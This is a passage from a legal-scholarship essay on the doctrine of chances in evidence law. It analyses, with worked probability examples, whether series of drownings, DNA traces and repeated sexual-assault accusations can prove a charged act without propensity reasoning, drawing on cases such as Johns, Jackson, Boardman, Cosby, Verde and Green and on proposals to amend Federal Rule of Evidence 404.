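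The rates need not be equal in practice. Wiring bad enough to burn three houses in ten would be remarkable, so jurors could reasonably give that explanation less weight. But they would do so because of what they know about wiring, and the model itself does not limit high rates to people of bad character.

Evidence about when and where the rate changes can separate the explanations. A debt begins and ends, a plan is over once it has been carried out, and bad wiring stays with the house when the owner sells it, but a trait goes with the person and usually lasts. If the fires stopped the month the owner paid his creditors, debt would become a better explanation than a love of easy money. Bavli's equations can't account for such changes because they draw every incident from one unchanging distribution, so the dates make no difference. That assumption suits a lasting trait better than a debt or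 a plan, which may be one reason character seems a natural reading of his model.

A prosecutor who wants to rely on debt or a plan therefore has to prove it with other evidence, such as bank records or letters. With that proof, jurors can infer that the last fire was deliberate without judging the owner's honesty, and Rule 404(b)(2) lists both motive and plan as permitted purposes. If the prosecutor has only the fires, jurors have no particular reason to attribute them to debt rather than disposition, and Bavli's classification is much more persuasive.

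The surroundings can be hard to recognise as a cause. *Statistical Analyses in the case of an Italian nurse accused of murdering patients* (Dotto and Gill, 2022) examines why a nurse might be present at a surprising number of deaths. On a medium-care ward with many terminally ill patients, most deaths occur in the morning, fewer in the afternoon and fewest at night. A full-time nurse works mostly at the times when most patients die. An investigator who compares death rates with and without the nurse will therefore find a striking association that has nothing to do with how the nurse treats patients.

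In de Berk's case, the cause was apparently a trait of hers. According to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, there is a lot of evidence that she was on duty for more deaths partly because she was a better nurse than many of her colleagues. A conscientious nurse checks patients more often, so she finds deaths during her own shift that the next nurse would otherwise find. She also arrives early and stays late to hand over properly, and her superiors give her harder tasks. De Berk's rate of recorded deaths may therefore have been higher than other nurses' because of a stable feature of her character, her diligence. Jurors who know that a series comes from something lasting in the defendant may still be wrong about what it is.

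### Links between crimes

A Bayesian network can show the same point in a diagram. In a network for Smith's case, the top box would stand for whatever connects the deaths. Arrows would lead from it to three boxes, one for each wife, representing whether he murdered her, and from each of those to that wife's drowning. Relabeling the top box from "disposition" to "debts" or "plan" would not change any probability in the tables. For a faulty heater, the arrows would have to run straight from the top box to the drownings, since no murder comes between them. The diagram would then separate guilty explanations from innocent ones, but it would not show which was true.

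Networks can also help work out how much evidence from one case should count in another. *Modelling crime linkage with Bayesian networks* (2015) deals with crimes so similar that one person may have committed them all. Evidence for or against the suspect in one case can then count the same way in the others. Investigators who find exculpatory evidence in one case tend to "unlink" it and continue with the rest. According to the paper, this leads them to seriously overestimate the strength of the remaining cases.

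The error can be large. Suppose detectives are certain that one person committed three burglaries. The evidence from the first is 20 times as probable if the suspect is the burglar as if he isn't, and so is the evidence from the third. For the second he has an alibi, which is 50 times as probable if he isn't the burglar as if he is. The combined evidence favours guilt by 20 × 20 ÷ 50, or 8 to 1. If the detectives drop the second burglary from the file, the ratio becomes 400 to 1. Ignoring the alibi makes the case look fifty times stronger, though the detectives still rely on the similarity between the burglaries that made the alibi relevant. If they were less sure that one person committed all three, the error would be smaller, but it would not disappear.

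Other assumptions about the link can matter as much. In *Evaluating evidence in linked crimes with multiple offenders*, de Zoete, Sjerps and Meester (2017) applied Bayesian networks to a mock case. They varied whether investigators can tell the offenders apart, whether they know that certain traces came from the same person, and whether they know how many offenders there were. These seemingly minor differences led to substantially different probabilities that the suspect had taken part in a particular crime. De Zoete, Sjerps and Meester think it undesirable to demonstrate such networks in court, but recommend that experts and lawyers use them to check their own reasoning.

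If Smith had been able to prove that he was in another town when Margaret Lofty died, the Crown would have been tempted to leave out her death and present only those of Mundy and Alice Burnham. The jurors would have found two drowned wives nearly as suspicious as three. They should also have heard about Lofty, because her drowning in her bath while Smith was miles away would have been a reason to look for another cause of the first two deaths.

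## From a suspicious series to the charged act

An alibi for Lofty's death would have helped Smith against the charge of murdering Mundy only if something connected the two deaths. A prosecutor who relies on a series of events needs a connection too, because jurors must decide whether the defendant committed a single act, while the improbability concerns the whole series. Oregon's highest court overlooked this problem in 1986, but in 2021 it held that the doctrine of chances cannot supply the connection.

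### One accident and one assault

One morning in November 1983, Philip Johns called the police to report an accidental shooting. His wife Edna died the next day from a bullet in the back of her head. According to the Oregon Supreme Court's opinion in *State v. Johns* (1986), he told officers that he had come home from a night shift, that Edna had fired at him in the dark bedroom, and that the gun had gone off again as he tried to take it from her.

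The prosecutors had plenty of evidence about this marriage. Johns had told a witness that his wife was a liability and that he had to work out how to get rid of her, and her life insurance would pay him $80,000. They also called two witnesses from New Zealand to testify about Christmas Day 1977, when Johns went to the flat of his first wife, Barbara, with a loaded rifle. She grabbed it, he hit her on the head with it, and she escaped. He admitted to a policeman that he had at first wanted to shoot her and himself.

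The court rightly asked, "What does that evidence prove other than propensity?" It answered that the assault could show that "when similarly agitated in a domestic setting defendant will act violently and intentionally". That is a propensity, but the court quoted Wigmore's story of the hunters at length and upheld the conviction.

The court also gave trial judges a test for earlier acts offered to prove intent. Judges were to ask whether the charge required proof of intent, whether the earlier act had required it, whether the victims belonged to the same class, and whether the acts and their physical details were similar. If so, they were to weigh the value of the evidence against the prejudice it might cause. Nothing in the test concerns how often innocent people have such accidents. Johns claimed to have had only one accident, so the similarities the court listed between the two incidents,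 such as a failing marriage, a wife who supported him and a loaded gun in the morning, describe a man's tendency in increasing detail rather than a coincidence.

### The false set

When *Skillicorn* reached the intermediate appeal court, the judges saw that the prosecutor's argument looked like ordinary propensity reasoning, but *Johns* bound them to accept it. The Oregon Supreme Court then overruled *Johns* to the extent that it let prosecutors argue that someone who had acted deliberately before had probably done so again. It did so because *Johns* described one kind of reasoning and applied another, later decisions had already had to correct the resulting confusion, and, most importantly, the ruling had allowed propensity evidence in.

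The court explained the mistake through its example of the man with two proven thefts and a third taking that he calls an accident. Counting the proven thefts, it wrote, creates "a false set". The chance that all three were accidents is zero before the jurors consider the third item, and it would still be zero if he really had taken that item by mistake. The statement "not all three were accidents" is certain whether the third taking was a theft or an accident, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The two proven thefts also fully account for the surprising record, so there is no coincidence left to explain.

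Imwinkelried would count such incidents but keep their deliberateness from the jury. He admits that he and other commentators encouraged the court's view by using "loose language" suggesting that the doctrine applies only when the accused claims a succession of innocent acts. His revised position protects the accused from some prejudice, but it would also ask jurors to be struck by an apparent coincidence when the judge and both lawyers know that these incidents were deliberate.

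Skillicorn did claim two accidents, one with each car. The court noted that the prosecutor had not argued that Skillicorn suffered an extraordinary number of malfunctions. Such an argument would have been weak anyway, since one defect could explain both collisions, and Skillicorn said his employer had lent him the truck so he could fix its existing faults.

Both sides assumed that the doctrine, properly applied, avoids propensity reasoning, so the court did not decide the question and adopted Imwinkelried's account for the purposes of the case. It noted that some critics reject that account. The judges returned to the question ten months later, in a case without the false set.

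### Four crime scenes

Justice Nakamoto's majority opinion in *State of Oregon v. Homer Lee Jackson III* (2021) concerns a defendant charged with murdering four people between 1983 and 1993. All four victims, three young adults and one juvenile, were Black and had been engaging in prostitution in northeast Portland.

| Victim | Where the DNA was | Chance that another person's DNA would match |
|---|---|---|
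| TH, 1983 | On a belt near her body in a slough | About 1 in 1.32 million African Americans |
| AA, 1983 | On a cigarette butt in an abandoned house, where police also found Jackson's fingerprint | Less than 1 in 10 billion |
| LW, 1987 | Under her fingernails | Less than 1 in 10 billion |
| LT, 1993 | On a bite mark | About 1 in 3,896 males |

The prosecutors wanted the jurors in each murder trial to hear about all four scenes. They expected Jackson to say that he often paid for sex and had left his DNA innocently. They accepted that this could happen, because each scene also had DNA from people they did not suspect. But they argued that nobody could be so unlucky four times. A criminology professor testified that the chance of a prostitute being murdered in any given 24 hours was 1 in 160,000. He also thought a particular person's DNA would rarely be at such a scene on a given day, though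 how rarely depended on how often that person paid for sex.

The trial judge excluded the evidence. He thought that the prosecutors had not shown the scenes to be similar and unusual enough, and that Oregon's earlier decisions allowed the doctrine only to prove that an act was intentional, not to prove who had committed it. He also saw no way for the evidence to identify Jackson except through Jackson's character.

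The Supreme Court reached the same result by a different route. It assumed that the prosecutors had established the improbability, and agreed that jurors could infer it without judging Jackson's character. But it held that this inference concerns only the group of scenes. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that jurors who heard about only one scene would put the chance of an innocent explanation for Jackson's DNA at 1 in 3. If nothing connects the scenes, the chance of an innocent explanation at all four is 1 in 81, but the chance at TH's scene is still 1 in 3. The court wrote that the doctrine by itself "never changes the underlying odds with which we started". Likewise, in the bathtub example, the chance that Smith had murdered Mundy stayed at 9.1% when every husband carried the same risk.

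Without an assumption about Smith's tendencies, the coincidence can't raise the chance that he murdered any particular wife. Jurors calculate it from the chances they have already given to each death, and they would be counting those chances twice if they used the result to raise them. For the same reason, if they calculate that one of four scenes is almost certainly incriminating, that doesn't make each scene look worse. It would if they had learned it from somewhere else. Suppose that Smith had left a letter admitting that he had drowned at least one of his three wives, without saying which. In the version where every husband carries the same risk, the letter would raise the chance that he murdered Mundy from 9.1% to about 37%, with no assumption about his tendencies.

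The prosecutors then tried to supply the missing steps by arguing that because chance could not explain all four scenes, Jackson had probably been present at each murder and was therefore probably the killer in each. They did not mention his character in either step. The court asked what, other than the improbability, justified moving from the four scenes together to any one of them, and found that the prosecutors had only called the move "reasonable". It then considered a trial for LT's murder. If the jurors thought that Jackson's DNA had reached the other three scenes by chance, they would learn nothing about LT's murder from those scenes. The scenes would help only if the jurors believed that he had killed the other three victims, and the court concluded that the scenes' force as evidence came from his character as a murderer. It added that because the prosecutors could not have used a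 confession to those three killings to prove the fourth, they could not use weaker evidence of them for the same purpose.

This is slightly overstated, because some legitimate inferences also depend on the accused having committed the other crime. The man in Marshall's example has a motive to kill his blackmailer only if he committed the earlier murder. And a confession to three killings would be good evidence of a fourth, without any appeal to character, if it described a plan that included all four. The prosecutors in *Jackson* lost because they offered nothing of this sort.

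Justice Garrett, who agreed with the result, explained the problem more precisely. He thought the prosecutors had left out three inferences. The jurors had to infer that the four scenes had a common cause, that this cause could only be Jackson's unusual tendency to be present when such victims died, and that the tendency made his presence at the charged murder more likely. This is Rothstein's objection applied to this case, and Garrett quotes him. But Garrett also thought his colleagues had misread the rule, which bans reasoning from character and never mentions propensity. He objected to the prosecutors' argument only because they had committed to avoiding propensity altogether. The majority replied that the case involved character reasoning and that Garrett agreed. He had actually said that the argument relied on a propensity "whether or not" it relied on character.

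### Relevant evidence and enough evidence

The majority made two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first, about sufficiency, was that the state must prove each murder beyond a reasonable doubt, so prosecutors can't ask for a conviction for killing TH on the ground that Jackson probably killed at least one of the four. The second, about relevance, was that the coincidence adds no information about TH's scene. This second argument is much more damaging. Evidence that raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 11% is relevant, though nobody could be convicted on it.

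Before a criminal case reaches the jury, prosecutors must meet the burden of production by offering enough evidence on every element of the crime for a reasonable jury to find it proved. Imwinkelried concedes that the doctrine of chances shows only that "one or some" of the deaths were not accidents, which establishes a crime but does not identify a particular victim. He also describes courts as treating the coincidence as "some evidence" of an element, which is a modest claim. The doctrine alone may therefore not carry the burden of production, and prosecutors will usually need other evidence about the charged incident.

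Prosecutors often have other evidence. In the trial of Martha Woods, for example, a medical expert put the probability that Paul was smothered at 75%. The coincidence can raise that figure only if something connects Paul's death to the other children's. Otherwise, their illnesses have a likelihood ratio of 1 for his death, and the figure remains 75%. Imwinkelried's concession therefore goes further than he intends, because without a connection between the incidents, the coincidence is irrelevant to the charged act, however much other evidence accompanies it.

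If there is a connection, relevance is easy to establish, and sufficiency depends on how strong the connection is. In the bathtub example, the connection was a tendency to murder, so a judge who thought it strong enough to convict would be relying on propensity.

### Plan, motive and method

A plan could connect the incidents without such a tendency, because a single decision can cover several acts. If Smith had written in 1912 that he would marry, insure and drown three women, the note would have connected the later deaths to Mundy's. But the note would then have been the main evidence, and the jurors would hardly have needed the coincidence. Without such a note, the Crown would have needed other grounds of the kind Marshall requires of anyone who alleges a plan. A plan was no help against Johns, because his two crimes were six years apart and on opposite sides of the Pacific, and nobody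 suggested that he had planned both from the start.

Evidence of motive is strongest when the earlier incident involved the same victim. The court in *Johns* said that an attack on the same wife a year earlier would "undoubtedly be admissible". Hostility to Edna in 1982 would probably have lasted into 1983, whatever Johns felt about anyone else. The motive argument is harder to make when the victims are different. In *Johns* the prosecutors argued that the defendant, "when faced with a disintegrating marriage", reacts by threatening his wife's life. A failing marriage gives many people a reason for anger, so this argument distinguishes Johns by how he responded to it.

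The facts of the Oregon Supreme Court's *State v. Tena* (2018) show the same thing. In one of the earlier attacks, Tena punched and strangled a woman over two and a half hours and accused her of wanting other men. The court rejected both the doctrine of chances and the hostile-motive theory. Jealousy is a motive, but if it returns with each new partner, the constant factor is the man, and his motive is hard to distinguish from a trait.

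Prosecutors use an offender's distinctive method to prove identity. If an offender has done something in a way that hardly anyone else would, and the person who committed the charged crime did it in the same way, they are probably the same person. The standard is strict. The court in *Johns* required a "signature" to prove identity, but accepted looser similarities to prove intent. Garrett pointed out that the identity inference is propensity reasoning, since it assumes that an offender who has used a distinctive method once will use it again. He thought courts were right to allow it, and took that as proof that the rule cannot prohibit every inference from a propensity.

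One kind of connection does avoid the problem. Suppose that one gun, which never left its owner's hands, killed four people. Jurors would know that one person committed all four murders and would only have to decide who it was. Suppose also that the killer had a 1 in 2 chance of leaving DNA at each scene and that an innocent regular visitor had a 1 in 20 chance. DNA at one scene would have a likelihood ratio of 10, and DNA at all four would have a ratio of 10,000 if the visitor's innocent traces were independent of one another. If he went to the same places every week, they would not be independent, and the ratio would be smaller. Either way, jurors would not have to assume that the suspect tends to repeat himself, because they would already know from the gun that the killer did.

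There was no such gun in *Jackson*. The prosecutors had also argued that a common method identified a single killer, but the trial judge rejected this after hearing a psychologist for the defence, and the prosecutors did not appeal that ruling. LT, unlike the other victims, had been bitten and brutalised by her killer. The DNA could not replace the missing evidence of a single killer, because its presence at all four scenes was what the prosecutors were trying to explain.

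The other scenes might still have helped the prosecutors in LT's trial in a way that their chain of inferences did not include. The DNA from the bite mark was weak evidence because about 1 man in 3,896 could have left it. On the defence's expected account, Jackson often paid for sex in that part of Portland, which made him more likely than most of those men to have met LT. The other scenes supported that account, and so made it more likely that the DNA was his, without any assumption that he had killed anyone. But a habit of paying for sex in one neighbourhood is a propensity, so under the definition in *Skillicorn* the ban seems to cover even this inference.

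## When the repeated event is an accusation

In *Jackson* the repeated event was a trace of DNA, and the parties disputed how it got there. In many trials for sexual offences the repeated event is an accusation. A woman says the defendant assaulted her, he says nothing happened or that she consented, and the prosecutor calls other women who say he did the same to them. The prosecutor argues that so many people would not independently make the same false accusation against one man.

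The House of Lords accepted this argument in 1975 in *R v Boardman*, in which pupils had accused their headmaster of sexual misconduct. The judges held that one boy's account could help prove another's. Lord Cross said that coincidence became less likely as more people made such allegations and as the similarities between them became more striking. Imwinkelried, in *The Evidentiary Issue Crystalized by the Cosby and Weinstein Scandals*, gives the reasoning the same form as his coincidence chain for the drownings. Several people have complained of similar misconduct, it is improbable that so many would do so falsely, and therefore at least one of the complaints is true.

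He calls this proving identity, which is a confusing name because Boardman's pupils knew who their headmaster was. The question was whether Boardman had done what they said.

### Lies, mistakes and borrowed stories

A false accuser may be lying, be mistaken, or have absorbed someone else's story. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman who knows a certain man has a 4 in 10,000 chance of truthfully accusing him of assault and a 1 in 10,000 chance of falsely accusing him. A single accusation then has an 80% chance of being true. If a second woman accuses him and nothing connects the two accusations, there is only a 4% chance that both are false. But the first accusation still has an 80% chance of being true, just as the odds at each scene in *Jackson* did not change.

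Now suppose that a man who has assaulted one woman has a 10% chance of assaulting the next and being accused by her. The second accusation is then about 200 times as probable if the first is true as if it is false, which raises the chance that the first is true to 99.9%. But suppose newspapers reported the first accusation, and the publicity raises the chance of a false second accusation to 5%. The ratio then falls from 200 to about 3, and the chance that the first accusation is true falls to about 92%.

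Independence therefore matters even more for accusations than for the drownings. News of one drowning does not cause another, but people who accuse the same man may read about each other or be friends. In *Boardman*, Lord Wilberforce warned that witnesses might invent a story together, and that a story might spread by "infection from media of publicity".

Honest mistakes can also share a cause. Imwinkelried imagines five people whose Harley-Davidsons disappear from their driveways at night within two months. Each owner picks the same man out of a line-up, and Imwinkelried thinks a judge would find so many false identifications implausible. But if one thief took all five motorcycles and the accused looks like him, all five owners may make the same mistake without having met.

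Judges have disagreed about who should deal with the risk of collusion. In *R v H* (1994), an English court ordinarily left it to the jurors, though a judge could exclude the testimony if there was strong evidence that the accusers had concocted it. The Australian High Court was stricter in *Hoch v The Queen* (1988), holding that a judge who sees a genuine possibility of collaboration must exclude the evidence. That rule protects defendants from invented stories, but it would also exclude many truthful ones, because victims of the same teacher often know each other.

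### How similar, and how many

Imwinkelried again compares the accused's record with an estimate for innocent people in the same position, but here the judge must first list the features the accusations share. The more there are, the fewer accusations of that exact kind an innocent person should expect. By contrast, one earlier crime can be enough when the method is distinctive.

His use of similarity has two problems. First, a judge who chooses the features after hearing the accusations can nearly always find enough of them to make the category small. Second, we would expect close similarity from copied accusations as well as true ones, so it is reassuring only if the judge has already ruled out copying.

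His threshold is also too low. He writes that if an innocent person could normally expect one accusation, the charge and one other accusation are enough to invoke the doctrine. But if false accusations arrive at random and innocent people in that position average one each, about one in four of them will receive two or more, which is hardly the "extraordinary coincidence" he requires.

He is more cautious about the estimate itself. Teachers and nurses deal with many people who might accuse them, rich people are attractive targets, and a politician seeking re-election is vulnerable. He thinks the judge should exclude the evidence if neither common sense nor data gives a sensible basis for the estimate.

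### The Cosby trials

By that standard, the case that prompted his article was difficult. More than fifty women had accused the comedian Bill Cosby of sexual assault, and many said he had drugged them first. According to Oliver's *Bill Cosby, the Lustful Disposition Exception, and the Doctrine of Chances*, it appeared in 2016 that prosecutors could bring only the Andrea Constand case, because too much time had passed since the other alleged assaults. They later asked the judge to let nineteen other accusers testify, relying partly on the doctrine of chances.

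At Cosby's first trial, in 2017, the judge allowed one other accuser to testify, and the jurors could not agree on a verdict. At the retrial in 2018 he allowed five, and the jury convicted Cosby. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2021 because Cosby had relied on an earlier prosecutor's assurance that he would not face charges. It did not decide whether the judge should have allowed the five women to testify, so the case produced no final ruling on this use of the doctrine of chances.

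Oliver had predicted that Pennsylvania's judges would admit some of the accusers' testimony as proof of a common plan. Officially, the state requires the crimes to be so alike that they are recognisably one person's work, but in *Commonwealth v. Tyson* (2015) an appeal court let prosecutors prove an earlier rape because, among other similarities, both victims were black women in their twenties who knew the defendant and had him as a guest in their home. Oliver thought Cosby's judges would reach the right result for the wrong reason. He argues that if fifty shop assistants had accused Cosby of petty theft, their testimony would be just as strong, because its strength comes from the number of similar accusations.

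Oliver therefore wants courts to use the doctrine of chances, but he accepts Rothstein's account of it. He values the doctrine because it openly relies on a propensity, while Imwinkelried values it because he thinks it doesn't rely on one.

It would be hard to estimate how often an innocent man as rich and famous as Cosby attracts such accusations. Imwinkelried asks how anyone could quantify the risk that publicity might lead a woman who met Cosby a decade ago to misremember what happened. But some of the evidence didn't depend on counting accusers. Cosby had admitted in a 2005 deposition that he gave women Quaaludes, a sedative, to have sex with them. If he claimed he believed that Constand consented, testimony that he had seen his pills leave other women unconscious would suggest that he knew what the pills could do. Marshall accepts this inference from experience.

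### Utah adopts a test

James Verde was accused of sexually abusing a twelve-year-old boy, and his lawyer told the jury that the boy was a "pathological liar". Prosecutors called two men who said that Verde had groped them when they were eighteen, and the jury convicted him. Lee (2012), in *State v. Verde*, explained why the Utah Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The trial judge had admitted the men's testimony to prove intent, which Verde had offered to concede, and to prove a plan, of which there was no real evidence. But the court said that the judge at a new trial might admit it under the doctrine of chances if it met four requirements:

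- The parties must genuinely dispute the point that the evidence is meant to prove.
- The incidents must be roughly similar, and similar enough to "dispel any realistic possibility of independent invention".
- Each accusation must be independent of the others.
- People must have accused the defendant more often than they would accuse a typical person.

Lee took most of this from Imwinkelried, insisted that "propensity inferences do not pollute" the reasoning, and adopted Imwinkelried's limited conclusion that one or some of the accusations were true. But a few paragraphs later, he wrote that similarity increases the probability that the defendant committed "all such acts". This much stronger conclusion requires a connection between the acts.

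In *State v. Lowther*, 2017 UT 34, the Utah Supreme Court held that prosecutors could also use the doctrine to answer defences other than fabrication (Bulkeley, 2017). Judges on the intermediate appeal court were less enthusiastic, and one of them suggested in *State v. Murphy* that the Supreme Court might reconsider using the doctrine even against a defence of fabrication.

*State v. Richins* shows how badly the doctrine of chances can go wrong. A fifteen-year-old girl saw her neighbour, Ronald Richins, standing in his yard and thought he was masturbating, though she conceded that his hands might have been in his pocket. Prosecutors proved that four women had previously accused him of exposing himself, and asked the jury about the odds of "such a misfortune befalling Mr. Richins on five separate occasions". But Pearce (2021) reports that Richins had admitted one of the earlier incidents,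 pleaded guilty over another and been convicted by a jury over a third. These three accusations were not misfortunes, and counting them as unlikely false accusations creates the false set that the Oregon Supreme Court described in *Skillicorn* the same year.

Richins's record also made an innocent mistake more likely. The girl's mother knew he was a registered sex offender and had told her daughter to watch out for him. A girl warned this way is more likely than other passers-by to misinterpret a man standing with his hands in front of him.

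The Utah Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It found that the lower court had misapplied the frequency requirement, and that the trial judge had not weighed the permitted inference against the forbidden one. Pearce warned that if the court was to keep the doctrine, it would have to explain it more carefully.

### Utah abandons it

The court overruled the doctrine less than two years later, in the case of Torrey Green, a Utah State University football player charged with sexually assaulting six women in separate incidents between 2013 and 2015. He said each woman had invented her story, variously for money, attention, help with grades or an excuse for breaking a curfew. The trial judge ruled under the doctrine that all six could testify in each case, and Green's lawyer then asked for a single trial. The jury convicted him on eight counts, including at least one involving each woman, and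 acquitted him on four.

On appeal, Green and the prosecutors both asked the court to abandon the doctrine. Durrant (2023), writing for a unanimous court in *State v. Green*, agreed that the doctrine had been "more confusing than helpful" and had strayed from the text of the rules of evidence. Under *Green*, judges in Utah apply only the ordinary rules on character, relevance and unfair prejudice, and prosecutors no longer have to satisfy the doctrine's four requirements. Heiny and Forrest, in *A Practitioner's Guide to Utah Rule of Evidence 404(b)*, list *Richins* as abrogated, and the Utah Attorney General (2023) said the ruling would make it easier for prosecutors to get evidence admitted.

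The court nevertheless upheld Green's convictions by the same inference. Durrant wrote that the other accusations "corroborated each woman's story", and that rebutting a claim of fabrication is a purpose unrelated to character. He also quoted the trial judge's aim of dispelling any realistic possibility of independent invention, which is the wording of *Verde*. Utah has given up the doctrine's name and safeguards but kept its reasoning, and Durrant doesn't explain how that reasoning works without an assumption about Green.

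The similarities were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The trial judge noted that most of the women had gone to Green's apartment, that he had put on a movie for several of them, and that four had met him on Tinder. But a woman who had been on such a date and then falsely accused him would describe the date accurately, so these details are about as likely in a false accusation as in a true one. A more telling similarity is that five of the women said he told them during the assault that they would enjoy it or were enjoying it.

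The evidence of independence was much better. Green pointed out that five of the six went to the police only after the *Salt Lake Tribune* began reporting accusations against him in July 2016. But all six had told somebody about an assault before then. One woke her roommate to tell her on the night it happened, and another wrote a poem about it in November 2013. The appeal judges considered these statements when deciding whether they were hearsay. They are also the best evidence against the suggestion that the newspaper inspired the accusations, although two of the women apparently didn't name Green until after the articles appeared.

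### Whether Rothstein's objection is weaker here

When Rothstein first objected in 1995 that the odds differ only because guilty people repeat their crimes, he was writing about accusations. Corroboration avoids this objection when witnesses describe the same event. If five bystanders describe the same car crash, each makes the others more believable, whatever the driver's habits. But the six women in *Green* described six different evenings. If the woman who woke her roommate was telling the truth, Green raped her in January 2015. That makes the woman who wrote the poem more believable only if a man who raped one woman in 2015 is more likely than other men to have raped another in 2013. In the invented example, the first accusation stayed at 80% until the calculation included a tendency to repeat.

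The objection is weaker when the defence itself connects the accusations. Suppose a defendant says six women met and agreed on a story. If phone records show that one of them had no contact with the others, the plot becomes less plausible, and the other five become more believable without any assumption about how the defendant behaves. The same applies if he says they all copied a newspaper article and one of them has a dated letter written before it. But this reasoning doesn't work against a defendant who says, as Green mostly did at his trial, that each woman lied for reasons of her own.

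A second accuser can also confirm a detail of the first accuser's account. If the defendant denies that the first woman was ever in his house, but both women describe the same unusual room there, jurors have a reason to believe the first woman was there. They still have to decide what happened in the room.

In another respect, the objection is strongest in these cases, because Rothstein's concession that the tendency may fall outside the ban doesn't help the prosecutor. A tendency to rape women, unlike a hunter's grudge, is a moral trait by any definition. When Congress wanted federal jurors to hear such evidence, it created explicit exceptions to the ban.

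## How rules and jurors treat the evidence

Congress made exceptions to the ban on propensity evidence in Rules 413 to 415. In a federal trial for sexual assault or child molestation, or a civil suit over either, a lawyer may prove that the defendant committed other such offences and argue that he tends to commit them. If federal prosecutors had tried Torrey Green, they could have called all six women without relying on the doctrine of chances. Whether the doctrine relies on propensity therefore matters mainly in cases outside these rules, such as those about drowned wives, burnt houses and smothered infants.

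### Exceptions to the ban

Supporters of special rules for sexual offences point out that other proof is scarce. David Hamer, an evidence scholar at the University of Sydney, explained why in a 2019 talk published in the Australian legal journal Hearsay. Abusers act in private, and an abused child may wait decades before telling anyone. By then the medical evidence is gone, and jurors must choose between one person's word and another's. But other proof is also scarce when an infant stops breathing at home, and Hamer would prefer one rule for all crimes. A special rule also forces judges to classify trials that involve both sexual and other violence.

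The exceptions apply where jurors are most likely to be prejudiced. Hamer notes that the risk grows when the other misconduct is especially reprehensible, such as extreme sexual violence. Federal judges can still exclude the evidence under Rule 403, as the Tenth Circuit explained in *United States v. Guardia* (1998). In *Character Evidence as a Conduit for Implicit Bias*, Bavli (2023) worries instead that jurors who hear about two earlier assaults learn little about how consistently the defendant behaves, so they may fill the gap with assumptions about his race, age or income.

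Bavli nevertheless proposes one more exception, for series of events that are unlikely to be due to chance. Judges would accept that this is character evidence and then weigh it under Rule 403, with particular attention to the law's policy against judging people by their character. Bavli argues that this would make the ban on character evidence stricter everywhere else. In his account, judges misread Rule 404(b)(2) partly because they think it absurd to exclude evidence like the other two drownings, and later judges cite those rulings when they admit ordinary character evidence. The new exception would let judges admit evidence of the drownings without misreading the rule.

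Bavli admits that the exception might swallow the rule, since a prosecutor could say of any repeat robber that innocent people seldom fall under suspicion of so many robberies. He would therefore limit the exception to trials in which the parties dispute whether the event was due to chance or design. In a robbery trial, everyone agrees that somebody meant to rob the victim, and the question is who. Bavli separates the cases by imagining overwhelming proof that the defendant committed the earlier crimes. The robbery prosecutor's coincidence argument would then mean only that the man has robbed before. In Smith's case, the jurors would still have to decide whether Mundy drowned by accident.

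The thought experiment shows less of a difference than Bavli thinks. If it were certain that Smith had murdered his two later wives, their deaths would no longer be a coincidence either, and the prosecutor would argue that he had murdered other wives. The parties dispute different things in the two trials, but the jurors make the same inference.

The exception would also be broad. Bavli includes earlier crimes that prosecutors use to prove knowledge or intent in drug and fraud trials, and an employer's earlier decisions to pass over women. He uses the example of five trafficking arrests first to show how jurors overvalue a record, and later as evidence that seems central to proving that a man knew about the drugs in his car. The same record could be both valuable and easy to overvalue, but the exception would then depend on how carefully judges apply Rule 403 in trials where Bavli thinks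 they already admit too much.

Steven Goode, whom Bavli cites, proposes an exception to the ban on character evidence that would let judges admit other acts to prove a criminal defendant's intent through his character, unless he agreed not to dispute his state of mind. This would give defendants some control over what jurors hear, but the exception might not apply to Smith, who denied killing Mundy at all. Goode (2024) would abolish the ban in civil cases because its history and modern justifications mainly concern protecting criminal defendants. That would remove the contradictions Marshall found in discrimination suits.

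### Rewording the rule, or leaving it alone

The Advisory Committee could also try to enforce the existing ban on propensity reasoning. Bavli (2024), in *Correcting Federal Rule of Evidence 404*, asks it to reword Rule 404(b)(2) to permit other-acts evidence only if the chain of inferences contains no propensity reasoning. He treats an exception for the doctrine of chances as a second, optional amendment. But he thinks the drownings are best understood as character evidence, so if the Committee adopted only the rewording, a judge would have good reason to exclude them.

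The committee that drafts the federal rules had considered a similar requirement in 2018 and declined to propose it. The committee explained, in a report Bavli quotes, that the requirement would add complexity and overlook that some acts serve a proper purpose but are "nonetheless bound up with a propensity inference". It gave the doctrine of chances as an example. The committee came close to accepting Rothstein's logic but concluded that the rule should stay as it was. Bavli takes this as a sign that judges are free to adopt his exception without an amendment.

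Imwinkelried thinks the doctrine already complies with the ban, so he sees no need for an amendment. He wants judges to enforce his conditions on similarity and frequency, which would keep out a good deal of weak evidence. But Utah's courts abandoned a version of those conditions after eleven years. The conditions also test only how remarkable the series is, not how much it reveals about the charged act.

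A stricter balancing test would spare judges from deciding whether Imwinkelried or Rothstein was right about the inferences, though they would still have to estimate the probative value of the series. Rule 403 favours admission, so close cases go to the prosecutor. Capra and Richter (2018), in *Character Assassination*, would admit a criminal defendant's other acts only if their probative value outweighed the prejudice. Rule 609 already sets this standard for prosecutors who use a defendant's past felony convictions to attack his credibility as a witness. Capra was the committee's reporter, but the committee proposed no substantive change that year.

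Rothstein expects careful judges to reach tolerable results under the present wording. Rothstein and Coleman (2024), in *Prior Racist Acts and the Character Evidence Ban in Hate Crime Prosecutions*, apply that approach to the killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a young Black man who was jogging in Georgia when three white men chased him and one of them shot him. Federal prosecutors had to prove that the men acted because of his race. They used Travis McMichael's messages and social media comments, and a witness who had heard McMichael's father rant for five minutes about Black people. Rothstein and Coleman examine seven "gateways" for offering such evidence under the existing rule. One requires no propensity, another relies on a specific propensity, and a third is the doctrine of chances. Judges can therefore admit racist remarks as proof of motive while acknowledging that a man's attitudes can affect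 how he acts.

But many judges don't analyse the evidence so carefully. Bavli (2026), in *Trial by Character*, reviewed rulings under Rule 404(b) and concluded that as many as 40–48% of the decisions to admit evidence misapplied the rule. Prosecutors in new cases have had to state a non-propensity purpose since 1 December 2020, according to *2020-2021 Updates to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, but this requirement has not solved the problem. Bavli's percentage depends partly on his definition of character evidence. Someone who agreed with Rothstein that the ban may not cover very specific tendencies would probably count fewer mistakes.

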